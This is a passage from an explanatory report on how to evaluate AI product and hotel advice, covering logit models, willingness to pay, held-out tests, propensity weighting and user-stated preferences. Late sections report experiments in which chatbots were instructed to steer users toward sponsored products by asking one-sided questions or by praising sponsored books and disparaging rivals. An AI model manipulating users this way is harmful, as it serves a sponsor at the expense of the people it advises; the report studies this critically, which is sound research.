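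Allowing users to differ also reduces a known fault in the simple logit. Suppose users are split evenly between A and B, and the shop adds a version of B in another color that nobody cares about. The two versions of B should share B's half of the users. The simple logit instead predicts a third for each product, because it keeps the ratio between A and the original B fixed whatever else is on sale. The economist Gérard Debreu noticed the problem in 1960, according to the Nobel Prize (2018) website's account of McFadden's work. In a mixed logit, users who care about quality tend to move between the two versions of B, so A loses fewer users. An evaluator who works from online shop listings will often meet this problem, because the listings are full of near-duplicates.

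### From utility to dollars

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to the buyer minus what the buyer pays. In the random-utility model, dividing a difference in utility by *α*, the weight on a dollar, converts it to a difference in surplus. For a $70 user, *V*(B) − *V*(A) is 0.9, so B's surplus exceeds A's by 0.9/0.02, which is the $45 in the table.

Economists also calculate the surplus from a whole menu. A user who can see their own *ε* picks whichever option suits them best, and their expected surplus is

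(1/*α*) × ln[sum over all options *j* of exp(*V*ⱼ)] + a constant

For the $70 group choosing between A and B, this comes to $17 more than always getting B. B is better for them on price and score, but some would find A more comfortable or have another unlisted reason to choose it. An advisor that knows only the price and the score can't get them this $17, but one that asks the right question might.

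How much price matters also depends on whose surplus the evaluator counts. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (Heymann, Vasile and Rohde, 2022) defines the shopper's utility as willingness to pay minus price, or zero if the shopper buys nothing, and proposes that a recommender should maximize that utility plus the seller's revenue. The price is a loss to the shopper and an equal gain to the seller, so it cancels, and the recommender favors whatever the shopper would pay most for.

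This may be a sensible goal for a marketplace, but it is a poor definition of what is best for the user. Suppose each point of a headphone's score is worth $20 to a user. A is then worth $140, B $170 and C $160. The combined measure ranks B first, C second and A last, although A is the best buy for this user. Counting the seller's revenue can even rank a dominated product above the best one for the user.

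Heymann and colleagues tested their system on simulated shoppers because real sales data don't contain anyone's true willingness to pay. An evaluator has the same problem, and can either invent users whose weights on price and quality are known or accept estimates of real users' weights.

### The trade-offs that AI models make

The logit model can also be fitted to an AI system's choices. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 AI models from eight providers 3,600 hotel tasks, half with two options and half with three. The tasks used 179 real New York hotels at prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each model saw every task twice, with the options in a different order the second time.

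One task offered a $148 three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 and a $281 four-star hotel with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper one, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the more expensive one.

Five of the 28 models picked the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time, so their choices said almost nothing about price or quality. For the others, Kireyev estimated the weights on price, review score, star rating and other features from the two-option tasks. The main estimates use the logarithm of price, which means that a 10% increase counts the same for a cheap hotel as for an expensive one. Willingness to pay for a review point therefore depends on the price level, and Kireyev reports it at $250 a night:

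willingness to pay = (weight on a review point / weight on log price) × $250

On one subset of tasks, for example, the weights for GPT-5.4 Mini were 3.69 and 4.34, which gives about $212.

Among the twenty models with weights precise enough to compare, willingness to pay for one point on the ten-point review scale ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. It also varied within a model family, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for its Mini version and $500 for the still smaller Nano. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. More capable models chose more consistently, but they did not reliably favor either price or quality.

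PriceBench measures which hotels models tend to choose, not whether those choices are good advice. The prompt is for a one-night booking and includes no information about the guest, so there is no right answer. When two models choose different hotels for the same traveler, one has usually chosen the worse hotel, but the benchmark can't show which. A $146 difference in average price between models does show that the choice of model can matter a lot to someone who lets a model book for them.

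Kireyev also collected estimates of what a review point is worth to people, converted to a $250 room:

| Evidence | Value of one review point |
|---|---|
| How hotel prices move with review scores | $2 to $22 |
| Expedia searches with randomly ordered hotels | Zero or less |
| Travelocity bookings | About $30 for one site's rating, $61 for two ratings combined |
| The 20 AI models | $68 to $1,071, median $269 |

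Every model is above the human range, which suggests that many of them would overspend on behalf of a typical guest. But the comparison is rough, because hotel prices depend on competition and costs as well as on what guests would pay, and because people on a booking site have to search for hotels that the models saw side by side. Kireyev collected no human choices on the PriceBench tasks. Giving the same cards to people spending their own money would be a much better comparison.

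Even that would not produce one correct figure, because people differ so much. Kireyev cites a study of tourists in which 28% belonged to a group whose choices hardly depended on price. A model that spends freely could suit that group well and still advise most other people badly.

### Telling the model who the user is

If an evaluator states a user's preferences, a model's choices can be right or wrong for that user. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues tried something close to this in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). They gave three models 240 choices between Hong Kong hotel rooms, with the same features as in the 2015 survey. They used the human figures only as a reference, not as correct answers.

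When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheapest room every time. This fits the request, but a real student might pay a little extra for a room they could cancel.

When the user was a business traveler whose company paid for everything, the value of access to the hotel's club, estimated from the model's choices, was HK$92,562 a night. The figure for human business travelers was HK$513. The larger figure means price had almost no effect on the model's choices. It is not a believable valuation, since no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. Ignoring price is partly reasonable when the company is paying, and an evaluator would have to decide whether the company's money counts.

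Reusens and colleagues also showed the models a user's past choices. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the estimates for club access rose to between 6 and 10 times their original level. Three choices are evidence that a user cares about comfort, but the user may just have liked those rooms. In the headphone example, three purchases of B made it more likely that the user belonged to the $70 group, but were not evidence that anyone would pay $700.

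The estimates also changed when Kireyev retested six models with different prompts. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its estimate from $1,020 a point to $147. Telling the models that they were booking for a value-conscious client raised all six estimates, with Gemma2 9B's rising from $70 to $215. Many people would expect such a client to want a cheaper room, although "value" could also mean a good room for the money. The models' ranking by estimate changed much less than the dollar amounts, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single figure.

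Some changes in wording also change the information. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when Reusens and colleagues removed the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails. They suspect that longer descriptions make a feature seem more important, which would give sellers a way to manipulate an AI advisor. That may be true, but a club with free breakfast is also worth more than one with unknown benefits. Lengthening the description without adding information would be a cleaner test.

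### When a high price looks like quality

People often take a high price as a sign that a product is good, and some models seem to do the same. GPT-5.4 Nano had nearly twice the odds of choosing a hotel in the second-cheapest tenth of prices as an otherwise similar hotel in the cheapest tenth.

This distorts estimates of willingness to pay. Suppose a user would pay $30 per point of quality and believes that every extra $100 in price brings one point that the listing doesn't show. They expect to get $30 worth of hidden quality for each extra $100, so a higher price puts them off only 70% as much as it otherwise would. An analyst who doesn't know about this belief will estimate their willingness to pay at 30/0.7, or about $43 a point. This is above the $40 threshold, so the answer key switches from A to B.

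The switch is a mistake only if the belief is false. If B's extra $60 does bring another 0.6 points, B is 2.1 points better than A, which is worth $63 to this user, so B is the right answer. If the listed scores cover everything, the difference is worth only $45, so A is right. Tests can avoid this problem by using invented products, but purchase records have it even when buyers don't hold this belief, because expensive products are often better in ways that nobody recorded.

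When Reusens and colleagues combined the business traveler with three expensive past choices, the effect was strong enough to turn Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated weight on price positive, meaning that a higher price made an option more attractive. The model may have treated price as a sign of comfort, or it may just have copied the pattern in the past choices. Either way, dividing by that weight gives a negative willingness to pay for every desirable feature, which makes no sense.

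A price weight close to zero is also a problem, because a tiny change in it can shift the willingness-to-pay ratio by thousands of dollars. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that calculating willingness to pay as a ratio of weights is a substantive problem in general. An evaluator should at least check how precisely the data determine the price weight before using the ratio in an answer key.

### Willingness to pay and ability to pay

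The $20 users may care about sound just as much as the $70 users but have less money. One version of the model in Woerman's slides divides price by income, much as Wu and colleagues divided it by wealth. Under that version, two people with the same taste for quality would be willing to pay $20 and $70 a point if the second earned 3.5 times as much as the first.

A can still be the right recommendation for the poorer user, who has other uses for the $60 and would not be helped by an advisor that ignored their budget. But a low willingness to pay doesn't always mean that a product would do the user little good, since someone who urgently needs medicine can't offer more money than they can get.

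Comparing users is harder because a dollar can matter more to some than to others. In dollars, recommending B to everyone is slightly better than recommending A, because half of the users gain $45 each and the other half lose $30 each. But if the groups differ only in income, a dollar matters 3.5 times as much to the poorer users. Their $30 loss is then as serious as a $105 loss for the richer users, and B does more harm than good overall. McFadden notes that adding up dollar gains and losses can rank policies properly when an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. This is seldom true of the people who use an AI advisor.

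## Can clicks, purchases and ratings serve as the answer key?

Economists use purchases to estimate what people are willing to pay. An evaluator could instead treat the purchase itself as the right answer. If a user bought headphones B, the evaluator hides the purchase from the advisor, asks for a recommendation and checks whether it is B. Developers have long used this method to test recommender systems, the programs that suggest films and products on websites. The method requires no experts or surveys, and a large shop already has millions of purchases to use.

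### The held-out test

The evaluator removes one or more items from a user's history, gives the recommender the rest and asks it to rank the products the user might want next. The removed items are the held-out items, and a good recommender should put them near the top. One common score is recall at *k*, the share of held-out items that appear among the first *k* recommendations:

recall at *k* = (held-out items in the top *k*) / (all held-out items)

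Another is discounted gain, which gives more credit for a higher position:

discounted gain = sum over ranks *r* of hit(*r*) / log₂(*r* + 1)

Here hit(*r*) is 1 if the product at rank *r* is a held-out item and 0 otherwise. A held-out item earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third, 0.43 in fourth and 0.39 in fifth.

Suppose a shop sells five pairs of headphones, A to E. A user bought B, and two recommenders each rank all five without data on that purchase.

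| Ranking | Place of B | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2nd | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| D, E, A, B, C | 4th | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The evaluator averages these scores over many users. For an advisor that names a single product, only recall at 1 matters, and both recommenders fail on it.

None of these scores measures how bad a mistake was. For a user who would pay $20 per point of quality and bought A, recommending C is a worse mistake than recommending B, but recall at 1 is zero in both cases. It is also zero if the user bought B in black and the advisor suggested B in blue.

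Heymann and colleagues therefore also reported how much utility their simulated shoppers would get from the best product in the top *k*. This measure is much closer to regret, but it requires knowing the shoppers' utilities. They also point out that a click is free, so a high price discourages buying but not clicking. Someone may click on $400 headphones out of curiosity, so clicks are a worse answer key than purchases when the advice has to weigh price against quality.

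### People can only buy what they have seen

A log is a site's record of what it showed people and what they did. If the site never showed product B to a user who would have loved it, the user may have bought product A instead, and the held-out test will then count a recommendation of B as wrong.

This is a serious problem for tests of conflicted advice. If a chatbot steered shoppers toward expensive products, as in Zac and Gal's experiment, and the shop's log included their purchases, a held-out test drawn from that log would reward the next advisor for recommending the same products.

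It can also be hard to tell what a person saw. Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, typically lists 48 to 96 products on a page, and a shopper who leaves after looking at the first ten has not rejected the others. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) used data detailed enough to separate the products a shopper viewed from those further down the page, but researchers rarely have such data.

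Ratings have a similar bias, because people mostly rate things they chose. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a film site where horror fans would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while romance fans would do the opposite. Few romance fans watch horror films, so the site collects hardly any of their one-star ratings for horror. An evaluator relying on the collected ratings would rarely notice if a recommender wrongly predicted that romance fans love horror.

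Schnabel and colleagues measured the size of this error on a partly synthetic set of film ratings in which they knew every true rating. They compared two sets of predictions that were correct except for some false five-star predictions. The false fives were for films the user would give one star in the first set and four stars in the second. Across all the ratings, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. They then scored both sets on only about 5% of the ratings, selected in a pattern that imitated real users, and the errors were 0.011 and 0.173. The first set now looked far better because most of the one-star ratings it had wrong were missing from the sample.

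### Correcting for what people saw

Schnabel and colleagues corrected this error with inverse propensity weighting, a standard method in causal inference and survey research. It gives more weight to observations that were unlikely to enter the log.

Suppose there are *N* pairs of a user and a product. Let *δ*ⱼ be the score for pair *j*, such as 1 if the user would buy the product and 0 if not. The evaluator wants the average over all pairs:

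*R* = (1/*N*) × [sum over all *j* of *δ*ⱼ]

The log contains only some of the pairs. Let *O*ⱼ be 1 if it contains pair *j* and 0 if it does not, and let *P*ⱼ be the probability that *O*ⱼ is 1. The weighted estimate divides each observed score by its probability:

estimate = (1/*N*) × [sum over all *j* of *O*ⱼ*δ*ⱼ / *P*ⱼ]

The average value of *O*ⱼ is *P*ⱼ, so each term averages *P*ⱼ*δ*ⱼ / *P*ⱼ = *δ*ⱼ. The estimate therefore equals *R* on average.

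For example, suppose a shop shows each of 1,000 headphone shoppers one pair at random, A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who saw it | 900 | 100 |
| Visitors who bought it | 180 | 50 |
| Purchases divided by probability | 200 | 500 |

A accounts for 180 of the 230 purchases, so an advisor that recommended A to everyone would get a recall at 1 of 78%, while one that recommended B to everyone would get 22%. But the weighted figures favor B, since about 500 of the 1,000 visitors would have bought B if all of them had seen it, compared with about 200 for A.

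The estimates are also noisier for B, since each purchase of B now counts as ten. Chance would typically move the estimate by about 14 purchases for A and about 69 for B. Schnabel and colleagues tested a variant that divides by the total weight of the observations instead of by *N*, which often reduces the noise but adds a small bias.

Even with perfect weights, these figures don't show which pair visitors prefer. A visitor who would buy either pair if shown it alone counts toward both the 200 and the 500, but may prefer A. To find out, the shop would have to show both pairs together.

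### What weighting cannot fix

The shop in the example knows the probabilities because it set them. When users decide what to look at or rate, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities, and a wrong estimate makes the result wrong too. If the true chance of seeing B had been 0.2, the right figure would have been 250 purchases instead of 500. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) discusses using a small set of unbiased ratings to correct such estimates. An evaluator can get these by asking people to rate randomly chosen products, but they are expensive to collect, so there are never many of them.

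For a product that nobody saw, the probability is zero and there are no purchases to weight. This is common in AI advice, because an advisor can recommend products from any shop, while a log usually comes from one. If another shop sells the same headphones for $20 less, reweighting the first shop's log won't reveal it.

Weighting also doesn't correct users' mistakes. If every employee choosing a health plan saw the whole menu, every plan's probability of being shown is 1, so weighting leaves the log unchanged and the dominated plans that employees chose are still marked as correct.

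### Choosing something and benefiting from it

Recommender researchers also have reasons to doubt that people choose what is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may hope the host will take it away.

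Their model applies this to someone who looks at one item after another on a website. One part of the person is impulsive and continues whenever the last item was tempting enough. The other part thinks ahead and wants to stop at some point. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective part while it still wants to continue.
- *W* is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
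- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item is tempting enough to keep the impulsive part going.

The reflective part wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the impulsive part continues for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective part, which loses *W* on each of them. This gives

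expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility would be negative, the person does not visit at all. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results look like this:

| *q* | *p* | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gets a great deal from the visit and the other gets nothing. Session length alone can't distinguish them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a site can change only how tempting its items are, maximizing session length reduces the user's utility to exactly zero, the point below which the user would stop using the site.

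This result is striking because the site in the model is designed to help its users but misreads their behavior. Longer sessions can still go with higher utility, up to a point, if tempting items are also more valuable. The model also assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the real ones, and no log could confirm that assumption about welfare.

Few people buy mattress after mattress because they can't stop, so the model fits video sites better than furniture shops. But temptation can also distort a single choice. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each option an enrichment value *u*, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value *t*, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

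choice score = *λu* + (1 − *λ*)*t*

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. Ratings follow the same formula with a larger *λ*, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose *λ* is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Sitcom | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
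| Scrolling on a phone | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 2.25 |

An answer key based on clicks would pick the sitcom, and one based on ratings would pick the documentary. The documentary is the best thing for this user to watch, but it is a bad recommendation because the user won't watch it. If the site recommends only the documentary, the user will scroll on their phone instead and get an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the sitcom, the user will watch it and get 4. One of the three researchers did something similar, ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returning it unwatched four months later.

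An evaluator of AI advice has to decide whether to score the recommended option or what the user would do after hearing the recommendation. A gym membership may be the best option on the list if the user goes, but would otherwise waste their money.

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and found that recommending whatever led to the most enrichment worked better than following clicks or ratings. This is expected, since the simulated users followed the model exactly. The researchers also used 32 million real film ratings from MovieLens, but they had to simulate which films people were shown but passed over, because MovieLens doesn't record this, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The results therefore can't show that real ratings are a better answer key than real clicks.

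### What Twitter users said they wanted

A study of Twitter users provides direct evidence that behavior and stated wishes can differ. In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that this ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

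Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a test that used time spent as its answer key would have favored that ranking for politics too. The engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations.

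These effects are modest and don't show that engagement is useless as evidence. Ranking by engagement did a little better than chronological order overall but went wrong on one kind of content. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed that problem.

Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Because it was ranked by those answers, it was bound to score well on stated preference, so we can't tell from this exercise whether people would have been better off with it.

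### Comparing users with and without the recommendation

An evaluator can measure whether recommendations leave people better off, instead of whether they match past choices. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyzes a large randomized experiment at an online retailer that compared personalized rankings with a single bestseller list. Customers with personalized rankings searched more and bought more. Those increases could be good or bad for them, so the paper estimates a model of how customers search and choose, and uses it to calculate consumer surplus.

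In one study, personalization raised consumer surplus substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to its own profit. Greminger (2022) similarly found that rankings designed to maximize revenue can increase consumer welfare and fall only somewhat short of the ranking best for consumers.

Surplus estimates of this kind still depend on choices. If customers buy a product because they misunderstand it, the model may count the purchase as a benefit, which is the problem the Medicare economists argued about. The estimates do improve on raw clicks, because they can allow for what customers didn't know when they clicked. *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* concludes that a site that wants to maximize consumer surplus should promote products that are much better than they look in the listing. People rarely click on products that look poor, so a click log is an especially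 bad answer key for them.

Returns and repeat purchases are better evidence than the purchase itself, because by then the buyer has used the product. Wayfair turned off personalization for a randomly chosen subset of 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. Korganbekova and Zuber, who works at Wayfair, report that shoppers with personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. This is good evidence that personalization improved the average match between shoppers and products, but it doesn't show how many people got a worse product, because nobody shopped under both rankings at once.

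In a simulation, an evaluator can see the same person's outcomes with and without recommendations. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated a city in which 250 travelers went out after work, for instance to a restaurant or a museum. The utility of an outing was its benefit minus the cost of getting there. The recommenders learned from the travelers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers scored the outings on the 60th. They compared each outing with the one the same traveler chose in a matching run without recommendations.

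| Recommendations | Average utility | Travelers worse off | Travelers better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Only if estimated regret was below a limit | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| With perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

Ordinary recommendations raised average utility but left almost 40% of the travelers worse off. Those travelers lost 0.387 on average, which is large compared with the average gain. Travelers who already chose by comparing expected utilities did worse on average with ordinary recommendations than without any. Withholding recommendations with high estimated regret cut the share of people harmed by about a fifth and closed about half of the gap in average utility between ordinary and perfect recommendations. This required making no recommendation on 45% of occasions.

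The study uses two comparisons that an evaluator of AI advice should keep separate. Regret compares the recommendation with the best available option, while harm compares it with what the user would have done alone. For the user whose utilities are 10 for one hotel, 7 for another and 0 for staying at home, recommending the second hotel always gives a regret of 3. The advice raised the user's utility by 7 if they would otherwise have stayed at home, but lowered it by 3 if they would have booked the first hotel. Regret better measures how good the advice was, and the comparison with the user's own choice better measures its effect.

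Even the recommender with perfect knowledge of preferences left 27.8% of travelers worse off. Uğurel and Yabe explain that it didn't account for congestion or for what each traveler would have chosen alone. The percentages therefore don't show how often real advice harms people, especially since the researchers wrote the travelers' preferences themselves.

### When there is little history and the purchase is rare

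Someone who buys a mattress every ten years leaves too few mattress purchases for an evaluator to hide one and predict it from the rest. Korganbekova and Zuber estimated that if Wayfair kept only the last seven days of each shopper's browsing, its algorithm's predictions would become nearly 50% less accurate and consumer welfare would fall from $25 to $18. Many people who ask a chatbot for advice give it even less information than a week of browsing would.

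Users give an AI advisor a request in their own words, which an ordinary purchase log lacks. If a shop records these conversations, an evaluator can run a held-out test with only one purchase per person, by giving the advisor everything the user wrote and hiding what the user bought. The conversation should come from a user who had not yet received a recommendation, because otherwise the purchase may reflect what the previous advisor suggested.

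How much personal history matters also depends on the product. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models utility as a mix of quality that everyone agrees on and personal fit, where *ρ* is the share for fit. When supply is unlimited, the gain from a public quality ranking is proportional to 1 − *ρ*, so it is four times as large at *ρ* = 0.2 as at *ρ* = 0.8, other things equal. Other buyers' experience is therefore a reasonable basis for an answer key for smoke alarms, since most people want roughly the same thing from one, but a much weaker basis for perfume, where tastes differ more.

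A held-out purchase cannot show that the user should have bought nothing, because the test begins with something the user bought. Adding visits that ended without a purchase helps only a little, since the person may have decided they didn't need the product, bought it elsewhere, or given up because the site was confusing.

Randomization is probably the most useful method to borrow for rare purchases. When two recommendations seem reasonable, a shop can choose between them at random with known probabilities and compare return rates among people who made similar requests. This could show that one mattress suits such people better on average, but not which mattress suits a particular person. Return rates are also an incomplete measure, because some people keep a mediocre mattress that is hard to send back, and most have never tried the alternative.

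## Can users say what was best for them?

An evaluator can learn more than logged behavior shows by asking users to give instructions before the advice, make choices in similar cases, or judge the result afterwards. For the headphones, a user might write "I care more about sound than price", choose between a few pairs of speakers, or report after a month whether B was worth $150. If these point to different products, the evaluator has to decide which to believe.

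### Instructions and choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions with choices in an online experiment with 267 people. The experiment used decisions about lotteries, such as whether to take a sure payment or a chance at a larger one.

Each person first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in new problems of the same kind. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their choices. Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5 to set up two agents for each person, one given the 13 choices and one given only the instructions. Each person then chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries, and the researchers counted how many of these choices each agent had predicted. Each person's bonus could depend on either agent's picks or on their own, so they had a reason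 to take every step seriously.

The agents that saw a person's choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's new choices, and the agents that saw instructions predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65%, so the choices added 9 points and the instructions added 6. The 3-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is less than half a question out of 13. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices got 75%, so Claude was probably using the choices about as well as anyone could.

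Two choices worked as well as the instructions if the lotteries were hard to rank or were a kind that often leads people to contradict standard theory. Two easy choices raised the score only to 68%, because nearly everyone makes those the same way.

The main problem seems to be that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. An agent scored 73% when it followed instructions that Claude wrote from a person's 13 choices. Claude's instructions were also over six times as long as the ones people wrote. A shopper who asks for "good sound, not too expensive" is being truthful but gives the advisor no way to decide between A and B.

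The agent based on people's choices worked better for 46% of them, the agent based on their instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Each person had to pick one of the agents to act for them. Where the agents differed, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. An evaluator therefore can't rely on users to say which kind of evidence represents them best.

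### What the later choices count as correct

Ellis and Huang used people's later choices as the ground truth. This is reasonable for studying how well people communicate their preferences, but it favors the agent that saw their earlier choices. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, that agent can learn the mistake and get credit for repeating it. An agent following instructions that describe what the person is trying to do will then score worse.

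For example, suppose a person can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. Many people take the $30. Now divide both chances by four, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Many of the same people now go for the $40. This pattern breaks expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If *u* is the utility of money and *u*(0) = 0, taking the sure $30 implies

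*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(40)

so the person should also prefer the 25% chance of $30. Economists call such reversals Allais-type behavior, after Maurice Allais, who described them in 1953.

Three quarters of the people in the experiment showed at least one of four possible reversals of this general kind in the first round. Each additional reversal lowered the score by 4.1 points for agents that saw instructions and by 2.6 points for those that saw choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to write down. Some of them may instead have made errors they would correct if someone pointed them out. As with the Medicare plans, choices alone can't distinguish complicated preferences from errors. An agent told to take the lottery that pays more on average would pick the chance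 at $40 both times, and its first choice would be wrong according to the answer key.

AI models resolve such conflicts differently. When the instructions and the choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent that had seen both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. Two advisors with the same information about a user may therefore recommend different things, and a test that uses later choices as its answer key will tend to favor the advisor that gives more weight to choices than to instructions.

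### When the advisor picks the question

Users often state their preferences by answering an advisor's questions, and even a truthful answer can mislead. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two invented users who want headphones. An assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both users truthfully answer comfort. The assistant recommends the more comfortable pair to both. That pair is right for one user, but the other cares far more about a third feature, which the assistant never mentioned and on which the rejected pair is much better. On Li's utility scale, this user gets 0.53 from the recommended pair and would have got 0.76 from the other.

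Li then tested this on 40 simulated cases. One model asked the question, and a second recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. After neutral questions, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The rate rose to 70% when Li told the first model to ask only about the sponsored product's strong point, not its rival's. The recommendation got worse in 12 cases and better in none. A milder instruction, which told the first model that the platform would benefit from a sale but that the model should stay helpful, changed nothing. The test shows that one-sided questions can lead to worse recommendations, but it gives no reason to think that shopping assistants ask such questions without being told to.

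An evaluator who checks recommendations against what the user said would miss this. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and found all 20 recommendations consistent with the user's answer. When asked separately about the questions, the judge identified that they left out an important trade-off.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

A choice that users make after the advice, with money at stake, may seem like better evidence than what they say. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, offered 2,012 American e-book readers such a choice. Each person picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 books with an average price of $7.40. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five AI models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". The search page and some of the chatbots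 only listed these books first, while other chatbots tried to talk people into them. Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and made the same offer again.

| How people met the sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Kept their book over $1 | Kept it after learning about the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, listed first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
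| Chat, listed first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, but they kept their books about as often as people who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created "genuine conviction" and that people valued these books at least as much as others valued books they had chosen freely. The result supports only Li's narrower description, that this one measure did not decline significantly.

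The offer measures whether the book was worth more than $1 to the person at that moment. Suppose a reader would value the best book in the catalog at $5 and the sponsored one at $1.50. She would keep either book, so the offer would show no difference between them, even though her regret from getting the sponsored book would be $3.50. A higher offer would have tested a different threshold, but Salvi and colleagues found in a pilot that almost everyone took $2. Even at $1, most people in every group preferred the money.

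The reader also can't compare her book with ones she never saw, or with ones that the model talked down. Under open persuasion, the models added warnings or other discouraging remarks to rival books far more often than to sponsored ones. She also has to value her book before reading it, just after a model has praised it. Any value the praise added is real if the praise was accurate, but she can find that out only by reading the book. Nobody in the study got to do so, because the researchers couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so the choices were still sincere.

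The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out some harm. The persuasion group kept their books 4.6 percentage points more often than the search group, but the 95% interval, adjusted for the study's ten comparisons, runs from −4.7 to 13.8 points, so persuasion could have slightly reduced how often people kept their books. Persuasion also raised the share of people picking a sponsored book by 39 points. If it affected only those additional people, an overall fall of 4.7 points would mean a fall of about 12 points among them.

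The result rules out the worst case, in which none of the steered readers thought their book was worth a dollar. That would have cut the overall rate by about 13 points, well outside the interval. So the models did not simply pressure people into picking books they had no interest in.

Persuasion may have done little harm here partly because of how the sponsored books were chosen. A chatbot's search returned the five books closest to the request, and one of these was randomly chosen to be sponsored. Steering a reader from one close match to another may leave them almost as well off. But a real advertiser might be paying for promotion because its product is overpriced.

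When the researchers revealed the promotion, 26 of the 404 people in the persuasion group switched from the book to the dollar, and 5 switched the other way. Those who gave up their book may have concluded that the praise was unreliable, or they may just have resented the manipulation. The net drop in people choosing the book was about the same in the group that had seen labels and a warning throughout, which suggests that resentment contributed. If so, the second choice isn't clearly a better guide to the book's value than the first.

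### Measuring the experience

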